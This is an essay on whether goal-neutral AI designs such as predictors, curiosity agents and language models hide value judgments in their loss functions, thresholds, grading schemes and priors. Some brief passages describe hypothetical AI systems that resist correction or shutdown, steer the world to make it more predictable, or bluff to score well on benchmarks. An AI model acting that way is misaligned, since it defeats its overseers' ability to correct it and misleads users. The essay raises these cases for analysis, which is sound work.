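# Hidden value judgments in AI designs that claim to have no goal

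## Designs that claim to have no goal, and what the claim means

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goal is slightly wrong could resist correction. Some researchers therefore propose building systems without goals. A *goal-neutral design* is one that its proponents say gives the system no preference about how the world turns out. Such designs fall into three families.

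A *predictor* outputs probabilities and takes no other action. Weather models are the clearest example. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), by Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, describes HRRRCast, which uses the current state of the atmosphere over the United States to forecast rain, wind and storms for the hours ahead. Running it several times with slightly different inputs gives the probability of a downpour. The most ambitious planned predictor is the Scientist AI, which would assign probabilities to statements about any subject.

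*Curiosity agents* act, but only to learn. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) compares them to players of 20 Questions, Battleship or Hangman, who do well by asking whatever narrows the possibilities fastest. The formal versions are called knowledge-seeking agents. *AIXIjs* (2017), which demonstrates them in software, says part of their appeal is that they need no arbitrary reward signal.

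*Self-supervised language models* learn to continue text, and the text itself supplies the right answers. In an example from porby's *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), Alice complains that her professor rejected her laser gun for the science fair, Bob sympathizes, and the model has to write Alice's next line, which will probably be more about the laser gun. Commercial chatbots start as models like this and then go through other kinds of training.

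### Hypotheses, utilities and losses

A game of 20 Questions can illustrate most of the terms needed to describe learning and acting. Suppose the player is trying to identify one of eight animals. Each animal is a *hypothesis*. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the player assigns to the hypotheses before hearing any answers, say 1/8 each. The player asks whether the animal lives in water. Four of the eight do, and the answer is yes. Those four now have probability 1/4 each, and the others have zero. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. The general method, Bayes' rule, is to multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so they total 1.

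*Utility* is a number for how well things have gone for an agent, and a *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history. A curiosity agent can have *information gain* as its utility, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the difference in entropy between prior and posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely animals give 3 bits and four give 2, so the question about water, which leaves four animals either way, always gains 1 bit. Asking "is it the otter?" gains 3 bits one time in eight and about 0.19 bits otherwise, an average of 0.54, so the agent asks about water. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences count. The agent here has a horizon of one question, so it compares single questions. With a horizon of ten, it would compare whole lines of questioning.

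None of this machinery is specific to curiosity. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that knowledge-seeking agents differ in implementation from the corresponding reward-seeking agent only in their utility function.

Predictors and language models learn by minimizing a *loss function*, a measure of error that determines how much each kind of mistake counts. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. For a weather model, it is often the squared error. If tomorrow has a 90% chance of being dry and a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain, a model that must give a single figure does best under squared error by forecasting the mean, 5 mm. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the best forecast is 0. The choice of loss therefore changes the published forecast even when the probabilities are the same.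 *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calls the loss function the most consequential design choice in an AI weather system.

### Goal agnosticism

The fullest published definition of a goal-neutral system is in porby's *FAQ*, which calls the property *goal agnosticism* and sets two conditions. First, randomly sampling the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of turning up an uncorrectable, dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world. "Negligible" here is closer to the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash than to one in a thousand. Second, nobody can describe the system as having *unconditional* preferences about the outside world. Any utility function it has ranks only ways of turning inputs into outputs.

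A predictor trained on records of both chess and antichess, the variant in which players try to lose their pieces, continues a chess game with winning moves and an antichess game with moves that give pieces away. It has no unconditional preference about the board, meaning one that holds in both games. In porby's account, training enforces this. If the preference for losing pieces carried over into ordinary chess, the predictions there would get worse, and the next update would reduce the carryover. As the training data includes more games, more authors and more kinds of data, the number of preferences that could hold everywhere shrinks towards zero.

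The *FAQ* itself raises the objection that, with enough conditions, one can write a utility function of this harmless kind for any agent, even a murderous one. It replies that the existence of a harmless description proves nothing, and that a system qualifies only if every attempt to describe it by unconditional preferences about the world fails.

A deliberately bad example shows why the definition needs both conditions. A box has a switch that selects either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which outputs whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. What the box pursues depends on the switch, so it has no unconditional preference about the world and meets the condition about preferences. But setting the switch at random produces DevilBot half the time, and DevilBot probably won't let anyone flip the switch back. According to porby, a broad language model is also a box with a switch,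 the prompt, but this switch has something like 10^500 positions and only one of them is DevilBot.

Adding other settings lowers the chance of selecting DevilBot from 1/2 to 10^-500 but leaves DevilBot itself unchanged. The lower chance offers protection only while the settings are sampled blindly. It does not help against a person who searches for the bad setting or a developer who trains only on it, and porby grants both points. The definition also uses words that someone has to interpret, such as "dangerously." Another case in the *FAQ* is a predictor that learns from all humans and ends up with the few values that every human shares. Strictly speaking, it would not be goal agnostic, but porby would be fairly comfortable with it. That attitude is sensible, but it is a judgment about which preferences are acceptable.

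In the comments under the *FAQ*, a reader asks why natural selection and dog breeding, which also shape what comes out of them, would not count as goal agnostic. In reply, porby concedes that the optimiser that trains a language model is *not* goal agnostic, because one can describe it as having preferences about the state of the model, which is outside itself. The classification depends on what one counts as part of the system. A thermostat alone is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but a thermostat together with its setting of 72 degrees is not. In the same exchange, porby counts a standing wish to know more digits of pi as a goal, which suggests that the curiosity family has goals too. Knowledge-seeking agents are neutral only in the weaker sense that they have no reward that somebody picked for a task.

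### Three different claims

If the box can exclude the training process, it can also exclude the people who set that process up. So "this system has no goal" may be any of three claims:

- (a) The finished system has no preferences about the world.
- (b) Its training never rewarded effects on the world.
- (c) Building it required no *value judgment*, that is, no decision that one outcome, error or interest matters more than another.

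Goal agnosticism is a version of (a) and is hard to check. When language models have to choose between pairs of outcomes, their choices form a coherent ranking, sometimes one their trainers never intended, for example one that values people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models highly ranked outcomes as an incentive for good work, and concluded that coherent choices on a questionnaire are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model anywhere else. Questionnaire answers therefore do not refute (a) when they are worrying, and presumably do not establish it when they are bland.

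Claim (b) is about the system's history. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn it into a requirement that the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the model not reward or rank a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. They call such training *consequence-invariant*. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the training of current frontier models does reward outputs for their downstream effects.

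Rewarding accuracy is not enough to secure (b). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a predictor that maximised its long-term accuracy could improve its score by making the world more predictable. The *FAQ* gives a small-scale example. Suppose that a slightly unlikely word early in a text would make everything after it easier to predict. Ordinary training scores each word separately, so raising the probability of that word only adds to the loss. If training instead rewarded the number of correct predictions over the whole text, raising that probability would increase the reward. Both schemes reward only accuracy, but the model can gain from steering the text only under the scheme with the longer horizon.

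Claim (b) can be true when claim (a) is false. For example, a predictor could be trained only on one person's behaviour. The data would be fixed, and the consequences of its outputs would never affect the training. But if it copied that person's behaviour perfectly, it would have that person's preferences, as porby accepts.

The weather example also helps to explain (c). Nothing in HRRRCast amounts to a preference for storms or clear skies, so (a) holds. It learned from an archive of past weather, and its score didn't depend on what anyone did in response to its forecasts, so (b) holds too. But Carpenter and colleagues had to decide how much an error about a violent storm should count, and more than 90% of their training samples are low-intensity events. For hourly rain and radar reflectivity, which indicates how intense a storm is, they made the weight on a squared error rise smoothly from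 1 in common conditions to 3 in very rare and intense ones. They chose only these two quantities partly because they matter most in severe weather. Other short-range forecasting systems use weights of up to 800.

Making some forecasts more accurate can make others less so, which means the weighting can favour some interests over others. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that adapting the loss made the probabilities for extreme winds more reliable but those for ordinary winds somewhat less so. Carpenter and colleagues stopped at moderate weights partly because heavier ones can make the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic. Leaving the weights at 1 is also a choice about how much storms matter relative to drizzle, and because so many samples are quiet, it directs most of the training towards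 quiet weather.

### Value-laden choices and how to test for them

Philosophers of science have long argued over which technical decisions are "value-laden", partly because they mean different things by the word. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four senses. Values may justify a choice, motivate it, or causally influence it through someone who holds them, or the choice may itself promote or damage something of value. Ward calls this last sense "objectual". In Ward's example, local governments base evacuation orders on a storm-surge model, so the modellers' decisions affect who survives, whatever the modellers intended.

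The objectual sense is the useful one for goal-neutral designs because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A design choice is *value-laden* if competent people with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen otherwise, and the alternative would have had different effects on things people care about. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) also applies the term to choices that serve cognitive values, such as simplicity. That broader use is fair, but it makes almost every technical decision value-laden, and the aim here is to distinguish between those decisions.

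Motives really can be missing. FastNet, a global weather model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, had this loss in its baseline version, averaged over starting dates and forecast times:

L = Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ)²

Here x̂ⱼ is the forecast of variable j and xⱼ the true value. The factor sⱼ comes from the data and puts variables on a common scale according to how much they usually change in six hours. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues report in *FastNet* (2025) that the factor wⱼ, which does not come from the data in this way, is 1 for air temperature two metres above the ground and 0.1 for every other surface variable, including wind. On the common scale, an error in surface wind therefore has to be about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as large as one in temperature to count equally. The paper cites an earlier model, GraphCast, for this weighting scheme. A developer can adopt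 such a weight without having thought about gales or frost. Choosing the weight at random, which Ward discusses as a way of keeping values out of science, would remove the motive, but the weight would affect the forecasts just as much.

We can find out whether the 0.1 matters to anybody by training again with a different weight and comparing the forecasts. The general test is to change one choice, hold the rest fixed, and see whether outcomes that people care about change. HRRRCast's storm weights matter by this test. In trials with a coarser version of the model, weighted training consistently gave better forecasts of where heavy rain and strong storms would occur than unweighted training did. For rain, though, raising the maximum weight from 3 to 5 made very little difference, so a choice can be value-laden between some of its options but not others. Some choices hardly matter. In FastNet,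 switching between two ways of connecting the map grid to the model's internal mesh had only a small effect on performance.

The test also works for language models. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which developers build on top of an existing language model to score a chatbot's answers during training. With the same preference data and fine-tuning, reward models built on Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, getting things done) and those built on Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, getting on with others). Choosing a base model is therefore partly a choice of values, even if it seems to be only about performance.

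Two things can spoil such a comparison. First, the rest may not stay fixed. Carpenter and colleagues note that the gap between their fine-grid and coarse-grid models reflects differences in configuration as well as resolution. Second, somebody has to choose the score that measures the outcome. Suppose someone judges rain forecasts by their squared error, but only on days when heavy rain fell. In the earlier example, the best forecast is then 50 mm every day, because false alarms don't affect this score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes this flaw. A fair comparison of two storm weights has to count both missed storms and needless warnings, and somebody has to decide how many needless warnings are as bad as one missed storm.

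## Loss functions and thresholds, or which errors count for more

How many needless warnings are as bad as one missed storm is a question about *inductive risk*, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Before Hempel coined the term, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had used this risk to argue that value judgments are part of scientific method itself. The argument has four premises:

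1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

If all four hold, scientists make value judgments as part of their job. In Rudner's example of factory testing, we want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The argument is about the logic of accepting a hypothesis, not about what scientists are thinking. A researcher may follow the customary 5% significance level, which lets through an average of one false positive in every twenty tests where there is no effect, without ever having thought about the consequences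 of error. By following it, the researcher still strikes a balance between the consequences of false positives and those of missed effects.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates the trade-off between false positives and false negatives with animal tests of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. A stricter significance level produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. False positives lead to needless regulation, which industry pays for, and false negatives lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. Douglas adds that scientists don't need to weigh ethical consequences where the chance of error is negligible or where an error would affect nobody outside the field.

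### Jeffrey's reply and the decision threshold

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise and argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His main reason is that one hypothesis can serve many decisions. For example, a doctor about to vaccinate children and a vet about to vaccinate pet monkeys both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The doctor has more at stake, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everybody with less at stake.

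Jeffrey assumes that a rational person picks the action with the highest expected value, and a formula for the decision threshold follows from that. Let *p* be the probability of the bad event, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against having done the right thing. Acting as if the event will happen costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Not acting costs *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

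*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the vet assigns a loss of 1 to throwing away good vaccine (a false alarm) and a loss of 9 to using a contaminated batch (a miss). The vet's threshold is then 0.1. For the doctor, using a contaminated batch is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, so the threshold is 0.001. If the scientist reports a 2% chance of contamination, the doctor should discard the batch and the vet should use it. Jeffrey's point is that both can act correctly on the same number. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.5 suits people for whom the two errors are equally bad, so it is no more neutral than any other threshold.

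Jeffrey's scientist only predicts and leaves decisions to others, and the case for building AI predictors rests on the same division of labour. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system whose central part only estimates probabilities. Anyone who used those estimates to block another AI's dangerous actions would still have to choose a harm threshold.

### Whether anyone can merely report a probability

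Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that to determine that a hypothesis has probability *p* is to accept the hypothesis that its probability is *p*, so the scientist is still accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey responded that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more the scientist's job than accepting any others. But he also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that its difficulties might be fatal.

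Rudner's answer still applies to a neural network, but through its developers. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, suggests that a program might come closer than any human scientist to Jeffrey's ideal, since its output can simply reflect a calculation. A network that outputs 0.7 hasn't accepted anything, but developers who release it accept that its probabilities are accurate enough, and how accurate they need to be depends on the use. Johnson compares two programs that recognise human shapes. One that switches on office lights can be wrong a quarter of the time, while one that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians has to be nearly perfect.

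People who report probabilities are often unsure of them. Parker explains in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that climate scientists can run many models and turn the spread of results into exact probabilities, but these are more exact than anyone's understanding of the climate justifies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore uses verbal categories, such as "likely" for 66–100% and "about as likely as not" for 33–66%. Its experts were cautious even with these categories. In 2007 they called several temperature ranges only "likely", although these were wider than ranges to which individual studies had given a 90% probability.

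Suppose the evidence puts the probability of an outcome somewhere between 60% and 75%, a range that fits neither "likely" nor "about as likely as not". Calling the outcome likely risks needless precautions, and calling it about as likely as not risks complacency, so an adviser has a reason to ask which would be worse. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion in this setting by generalising the assumption about the form in which scientists must report. Steele also repairs Rudner's answer to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. Privately holding a degree of belief may not be a decision, but publishing it is an act, and other people will rely on what is published. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* agrees that the panel cannot avoid translating its findings into categories like these.

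How far this applies to a predictor depends on what its users see. A chatbot that says "probably" has to put probabilities into categories, as does a product that displays a risk as low, medium or high, but a network that prints decimals doesn't. Parker leaves open whether the argument from uncertain probabilities succeeds and reports two doubts about it. Sandra Mitchell thinks it confuses belief with action. Eric Winsberg points out that on Jeffrey's theory people always have exact degrees of belief, which their bets reveal, so there is no second layer of uncertainty to make decisions about.

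Douglas's own answer to Jeffrey is harder to avoid, because it concerns decisions that scientists make before they assign any probability. In the most influential dioxin study, published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave the chemical to rats for two years. Pathologists have since classified the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working for a contractor hired by the paper industry couldn't agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Hiding which animals had received dioxin would normally stop pathologists from knowing which way an error would push the results. It couldn't do so here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers and most of the doubtful cases were in the higher-dose groups.

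A regulator who receives only a final probability never sees these decisions, and neither does the user of a classifier trained on the slides. The classifier estimates the probability that such a panel would call the tissue cancerous, so if the panel counted every doubtful case as harmless, the classifier would learn to do the same. Jeffrey's division of labour can separate the prediction from the decision about what to do, but it takes the labels as given and so doesn't remove the value judgments already in the data.

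Even when the probabilities are good, the choice of threshold affects who bears the errors. COMPAS is a program that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. As Johnson recounts, ProPublica examined more than 7,000 of its scores in 2016 and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. When two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can be equally reliable for both groups and also produce the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each. Judges make the final decisions, as Jeffrey would wish, but Johnson cites evidence that such scores sway their sentences.

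### What doubling a weight does

Designers choose the loss before they choose the threshold. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log likelihood (which amounts to the logarithmic loss that language models use) is not goal-directed, because its objective is a natural consequence of making observations. But they say a classifier does have a preference if it artificially puts double weight on one class.

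A short calculation shows what the doubling does. Take patients whose symptoms give them a true probability *p* of having a disease, and let *q* be the probability that the classifier reports. If errors on sick patients carry weight *w*, the average loss is

−*wp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), so the best report is

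*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 1, this is *p*. With *w* = 2, it is *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which doubles the odds, so a true probability of 1/3 becomes 1/2. A doctor who treats everyone above 1/2 would then treat everyone whose true probability is above 1/3, which is the correct threshold for someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The result looks like a plain probability but includes that person's judgment about the two errors. A reader who knows the weight can recover the true probability, since *p* = *q*/(2 − *q*), so the harm comes from leaving the weight undisclosed.

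Weights in weather models work the same way. In the earlier rain example, the best single forecast under squared error was 5 mm. If errors on the wet day count three times as much, the best forecast rises to 12.5 mm.

The claim is right that equal and doubled weights differ, and the difference is more than a matter of taste, because with equal weights the best available report is the true frequency. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, complains that sweeping arguments for the value-ladenness of machine learning overlook reasons of this kind, which have to do with getting things right. But it is slightly misleading to say that the doubled classifier has a "preference", since it does nothing to make people sick or well and its training uses no information about what happens to them afterwards. The weight reflects its designers' judgment about which error is worse.

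Equal weights are also less neutral than they look. If the designers keep the weights equal but include every sick patient twice in the training data, each of those patients contributes two identical terms to the total loss, which has the same effect as a weight of 2. The best report is again 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Randomly removing half of the healthy patients changes the best report in the same way.

This happens in practice without anyone meaning to distort the results. A hospital that studies a disease affecting 1% of the population may well recruit 100 sick people and 100 healthy ones, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about two cases. Each sick person then counts 99 times as much as each healthy one, relative to the population. A classifier trained on this sample would assign a 50% risk to somebody with the average risk of 1%, even if its code contains no class weights.

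Equal weights are therefore neutral only relative to a population and a way of counting it. Fornasiere and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that a language model trained on human text is not goal-directed *relative to its training corpus*. Somebody has to decide what counts as one observation. If sick patients have three scans each and healthy ones have one, counting by scan instead of by patient gives each sick patient three times the weight of a healthy one. A six-hour storm can count as one event or as six hourly ones. For language models, filtering web text or removing repeated pages changes the counts in the same way.

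There is often a good answer to what mix of data a classifier should use. If it is meant for the general population, the data should match that population, and any mismatch is an error that developers can measure and correct. But measurement can't settle which population to serve, and no census gives the right proportions for text meant to cover every subject.

### Proper scoring rules

A loss function is a *proper scoring rule* if reporting the true probability always minimises the average loss. Logarithmic loss with equal weights is proper. So is squared error, which for a reported probability *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Absolute error is not proper. If the true probability is 0.3, the average absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so the best report is 0, which means that the event can't happen.

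A proper scoring rule rewards only the truth, but that isn't enough to make it neutral. Johnson argues that a loss function ideally approximates the real harm of a wrong prediction and so takes on the values behind that measure of harm. His argument extends even to logarithmic loss, which has no obvious connection to harm, because Mark Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is equivalent, under mild conditions, to a weighting over decision thresholds.

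Imagine a crowd of people who all read the same forecast *q*. Each has a threshold *t* and takes precautions if *q* is above it. By the threshold formula, somebody with threshold *t* has costs in the ratio *t* for a false alarm to 1 − *t* for a miss. If the event happens, everybody with a threshold above *q* was unprepared, and each of them pays 1 − *t*. If it doesn't, everybody with a threshold below *q* took precautions for nothing, and each pays *t*. Let *v*(*t*) be the weight that the rule gives to people with threshold *t*. The loss is the crowd's total bill:

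- if the event happens, the integral of (1 − *t*)*v*(*t*) from *q* to 1;
- if it doesn't, the integral of *t* *v*(*t*) from 0 to *q*.

Setting *v*(*t*) = 2 everywhere gives (1 − *q*)² and *q*², which is squared error. Setting *v*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives −log *q* and −log(1 − *q*), which is logarithmic loss. Squared error therefore gives equal weight to all thresholds, while logarithmic loss gives about 25 times as much weight to people who act at a threshold of 1% as to people who act at 50%.

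If *q* equals the true probability, everyone in the crowd makes the best decision available, so expected loss is at its minimum under every weighting. The weighting matters only when a model can't get every probability right.

Suppose a region has three equally common kinds of day, with a 1%, 21% and 45% chance of a damaging storm. A small model that can distinguish only two kinds has to merge two of the three and report their average. Under squared error, merging the first two adds 0.020 to the total loss over one day of each kind, and merging the last two adds 0.029, so the model merges the first two. Under logarithmic loss, the figures are 0.123 and 0.066, so it merges the last two.

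| Predictor | Quiet day | Unsettled day | Stormy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 21% | 45% |
| Limited, squared error | 11% | 11% | 45% |
| Limited, logarithmic loss | 1% | 33% | 33% |

A harbour master for whom a missed storm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should close the harbour when the forecast probability of a storm is above 5%. A model trained with logarithmic loss leads to closures on the right days, while one trained with squared error closes the harbour even on quiet days. The organiser of an outdoor concert, for whom an unexpected storm is 1.5 times as bad as a needless cancellation, should cancel above 40%. This person does well with the squared-error model but would never cancel using the logarithmic one. Both losses are proper, and the two models have the same data and capacity. The choice of loss is therefore value-laden by the test of changing one choice and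 holding the rest fixed, even if the person making it has never heard of the harbour or the concert.

The difference is largest for rare disasters. Under squared error, a model that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand gets about the same penalty as a model that puts an even chance at 50.1%. That penalty is so small that training does almost nothing to correct the mistake. Under logarithmic loss, the penalty for the mistake about the disaster is roughly 3,000 times as large as the penalty for the other one. This is a strong reason to prefer logarithmic loss for a predictor that has to warn of catastrophes, and it rests on a judgment about what matters to people as well as on accuracy.

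As a model improves, different proper losses lead to increasingly similar predictions, so the choice among them may hardly matter for a very capable system. But the effect of an undisclosed class weight doesn't shrink as the model improves. If positive cases count double in training, even a perfect learner will report a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 1/3, however much data it sees.

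### Grading that rewards guessing

A version of the threshold problem arises whenever a language model can answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make things up partly because of how developers grade them. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives the better expected score even when *p* is tiny, such as when someone asks for a stranger's birthday.

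The paper's remedy is to announce a confidence target *t* and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9. This is the threshold formula again. A wrong answer plays the part of the false alarm, with a cost of *t*/(1 − *t*), and failing to give an answer that would have been right costs 1. Ordinary grading sets *t* to zero, which amounts to the judgment that a confident falsehood is no worse than silence.

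Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the ranking of models can depend on this judgment. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary grading puts o4-mini ahead by two points. With a target of 0.5, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. o4-mini stays ahead only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.04 points, a penalty that suits people who want an answer even when it has only a 4% chance of being right.

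Developers apply grades like these after a model has learned to continue text, when they fine-tune it or decide which version to release. The grades are separate from the loss the model minimised in that first training, so a model whose probabilities were well calibrated then can still end up bluffing. The remedy follows Jeffrey's advice fairly closely, because it states the target in the question. A person brainstorming titles can ask for a low target and a pharmacist for a high one, and the same model can serve both. The benchmark's designers still have to decide which targets to test, and whether a wrong birthday should lose as many points as a wrong dose.

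## Priors, or what a learner assumes before it sees data

A loss function sets how much each error counts, but a learner also needs some basis for predicting cases it hasn't seen. In a Bayesian learner that basis is the prior, and in a neural network it comes partly from the network's layout. Giving every hypothesis the same probability can make learning from examples impossible. Equal probabilities still look neutral when one knows nothing, as in the 20 Questions example, where the player gave each of eight animals a probability of 1/8.

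### No-free-lunch theorems

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem using bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Suppose all six were nasty. The last two could both be tasty, both be nasty, or be one of each in either order, which makes four cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case. If the four cases are equally likely, its expected error is 1/2, the same as for tossing a coin.

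A *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases as tasty or nasty, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data. An algorithm that expects more of what it has seen therefore does no better than one that expects the opposite. The theorem counts every mistake equally, ignores the cases in the training data and, most importantly, gives every labelling the same probability.

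Under that assumption, the taste of each kind of bowl is like a separate coin toss. Six nasty bowls give no evidence about the seventh, so no algorithm can learn to predict its taste. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the uniform distribution as an assumption that learning is impossible.

Other assumptions are even-handed too. Suppose there are three breakfasts, each tasty (T) or nasty (N). If all eight sequences are equally likely, then after two tasty breakfasts the chance of a third is still 1/2. We could instead treat the four possible totals of tasty breakfasts (0, 1, 2 and 3) as equally likely, and divide each total's 1/4 evenly among its sequences. TTT then has probability 1/4 and TTN has 1/12, so after two tasty breakfasts the chance of a third is 3/4. Both priors treat all possibilities alike, but somebody has to decide whether a possibility is a sequence or a total, just as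 somebody had to decide whether a six-hour storm was one event or six.

David Wolpert, who proved some of the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, doesn't think they depend on a uniform prior. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) emphasises that, loosely speaking, there are as many priors under which algorithm A beats algorithm B as the other way round. But this count matters only if we have no reason to take some of those priors more seriously than others. Under a weaker theorem, which needs no averaging, every learning algorithm does badly on some problem that another algorithm does well on. That is enough to show that every learner depends on some assumption about the problems it will meet.

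### Whether values have to fill the gap

If data never single out one hypothesis, a learner needs something else to choose between hypotheses. Johnson points out that nobody could predict anything from the facts alone, and compares the popular picture of objectivity to Joe Friday, the television detective who wanted "just the facts". Johnson calls whatever guides the choice beyond the data "canons of inference". The traditional canons include simplicity and consistency with accepted theories, and their only purpose is supposed to be finding the truth.

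Johnson offers two reasons to doubt that they do, both based on work by the philosopher Helen Longino. First, choosing between canons partly depends on what one thinks of the status quo. Someone who prefers hypotheses that fit accepted theories will tend to preserve any prejudice in those theories, and someone who prefers novel hypotheses may do so to get rid of it. Second, a canon can absorb the values of the society that uses it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. Treating everybody as one kind of patient was simpler, and Johnson thinks this simplicity came from taking men as the standard case.

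In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. If we assume nothing about a problem, accuracy gives no reason to favour one hypothesis over another. Simplicity and the other scientific virtues don't help unless we can justify them without appealing to accuracy. Dotan argues that the natural way to choose is to use non-epistemic values, meaning values other than the pursuit of truth. Because the argument starts from a theorem, it is supposed to hold for any subject and any scientist, however capable.

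Sterkenburg accepts the gap but thinks a factual belief can fill it. Suppose a chemist sees one sample of a salt form a certain kind of crystal and concludes that all samples will. The conclusion goes beyond the data, but the belief that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form supports it. Similarly, in machine learning, Yann LeCun and colleagues built an early image-recognition network in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. Their design assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too. That is a belief about images, and they adopted it to make the network more accurate. Sterkenburg also notes that if Hume was right that nothing justifies our assumptions about unseen cases, then moral values don't justify them either.

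Other considerations still influence the design. LeCun's group trained on squared error because their training method can't directly minimize the share of wrong answers. Theorists often assume that examples are independent draws from a single source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical reasons like these should be classed with moral and social values.

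This reply seems right to me as far as the general argument goes, but it doesn't dispose of Ambien.

The belief that men and women clear the drug at the same rate is factual, and a trial comparing them could have corrected it. But relying on a factual belief without checking it can still involve a value judgment. It did here, because checking would have meant more work for the researchers, while not checking put women at risk when they drove the next morning.

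### The bet on compressible data

The most general assumption a learner can make is that the world has patterns. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly require a program about as long as the list itself. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform distribution over datasets therefore assigns nearly all its probability to data without usable patterns.

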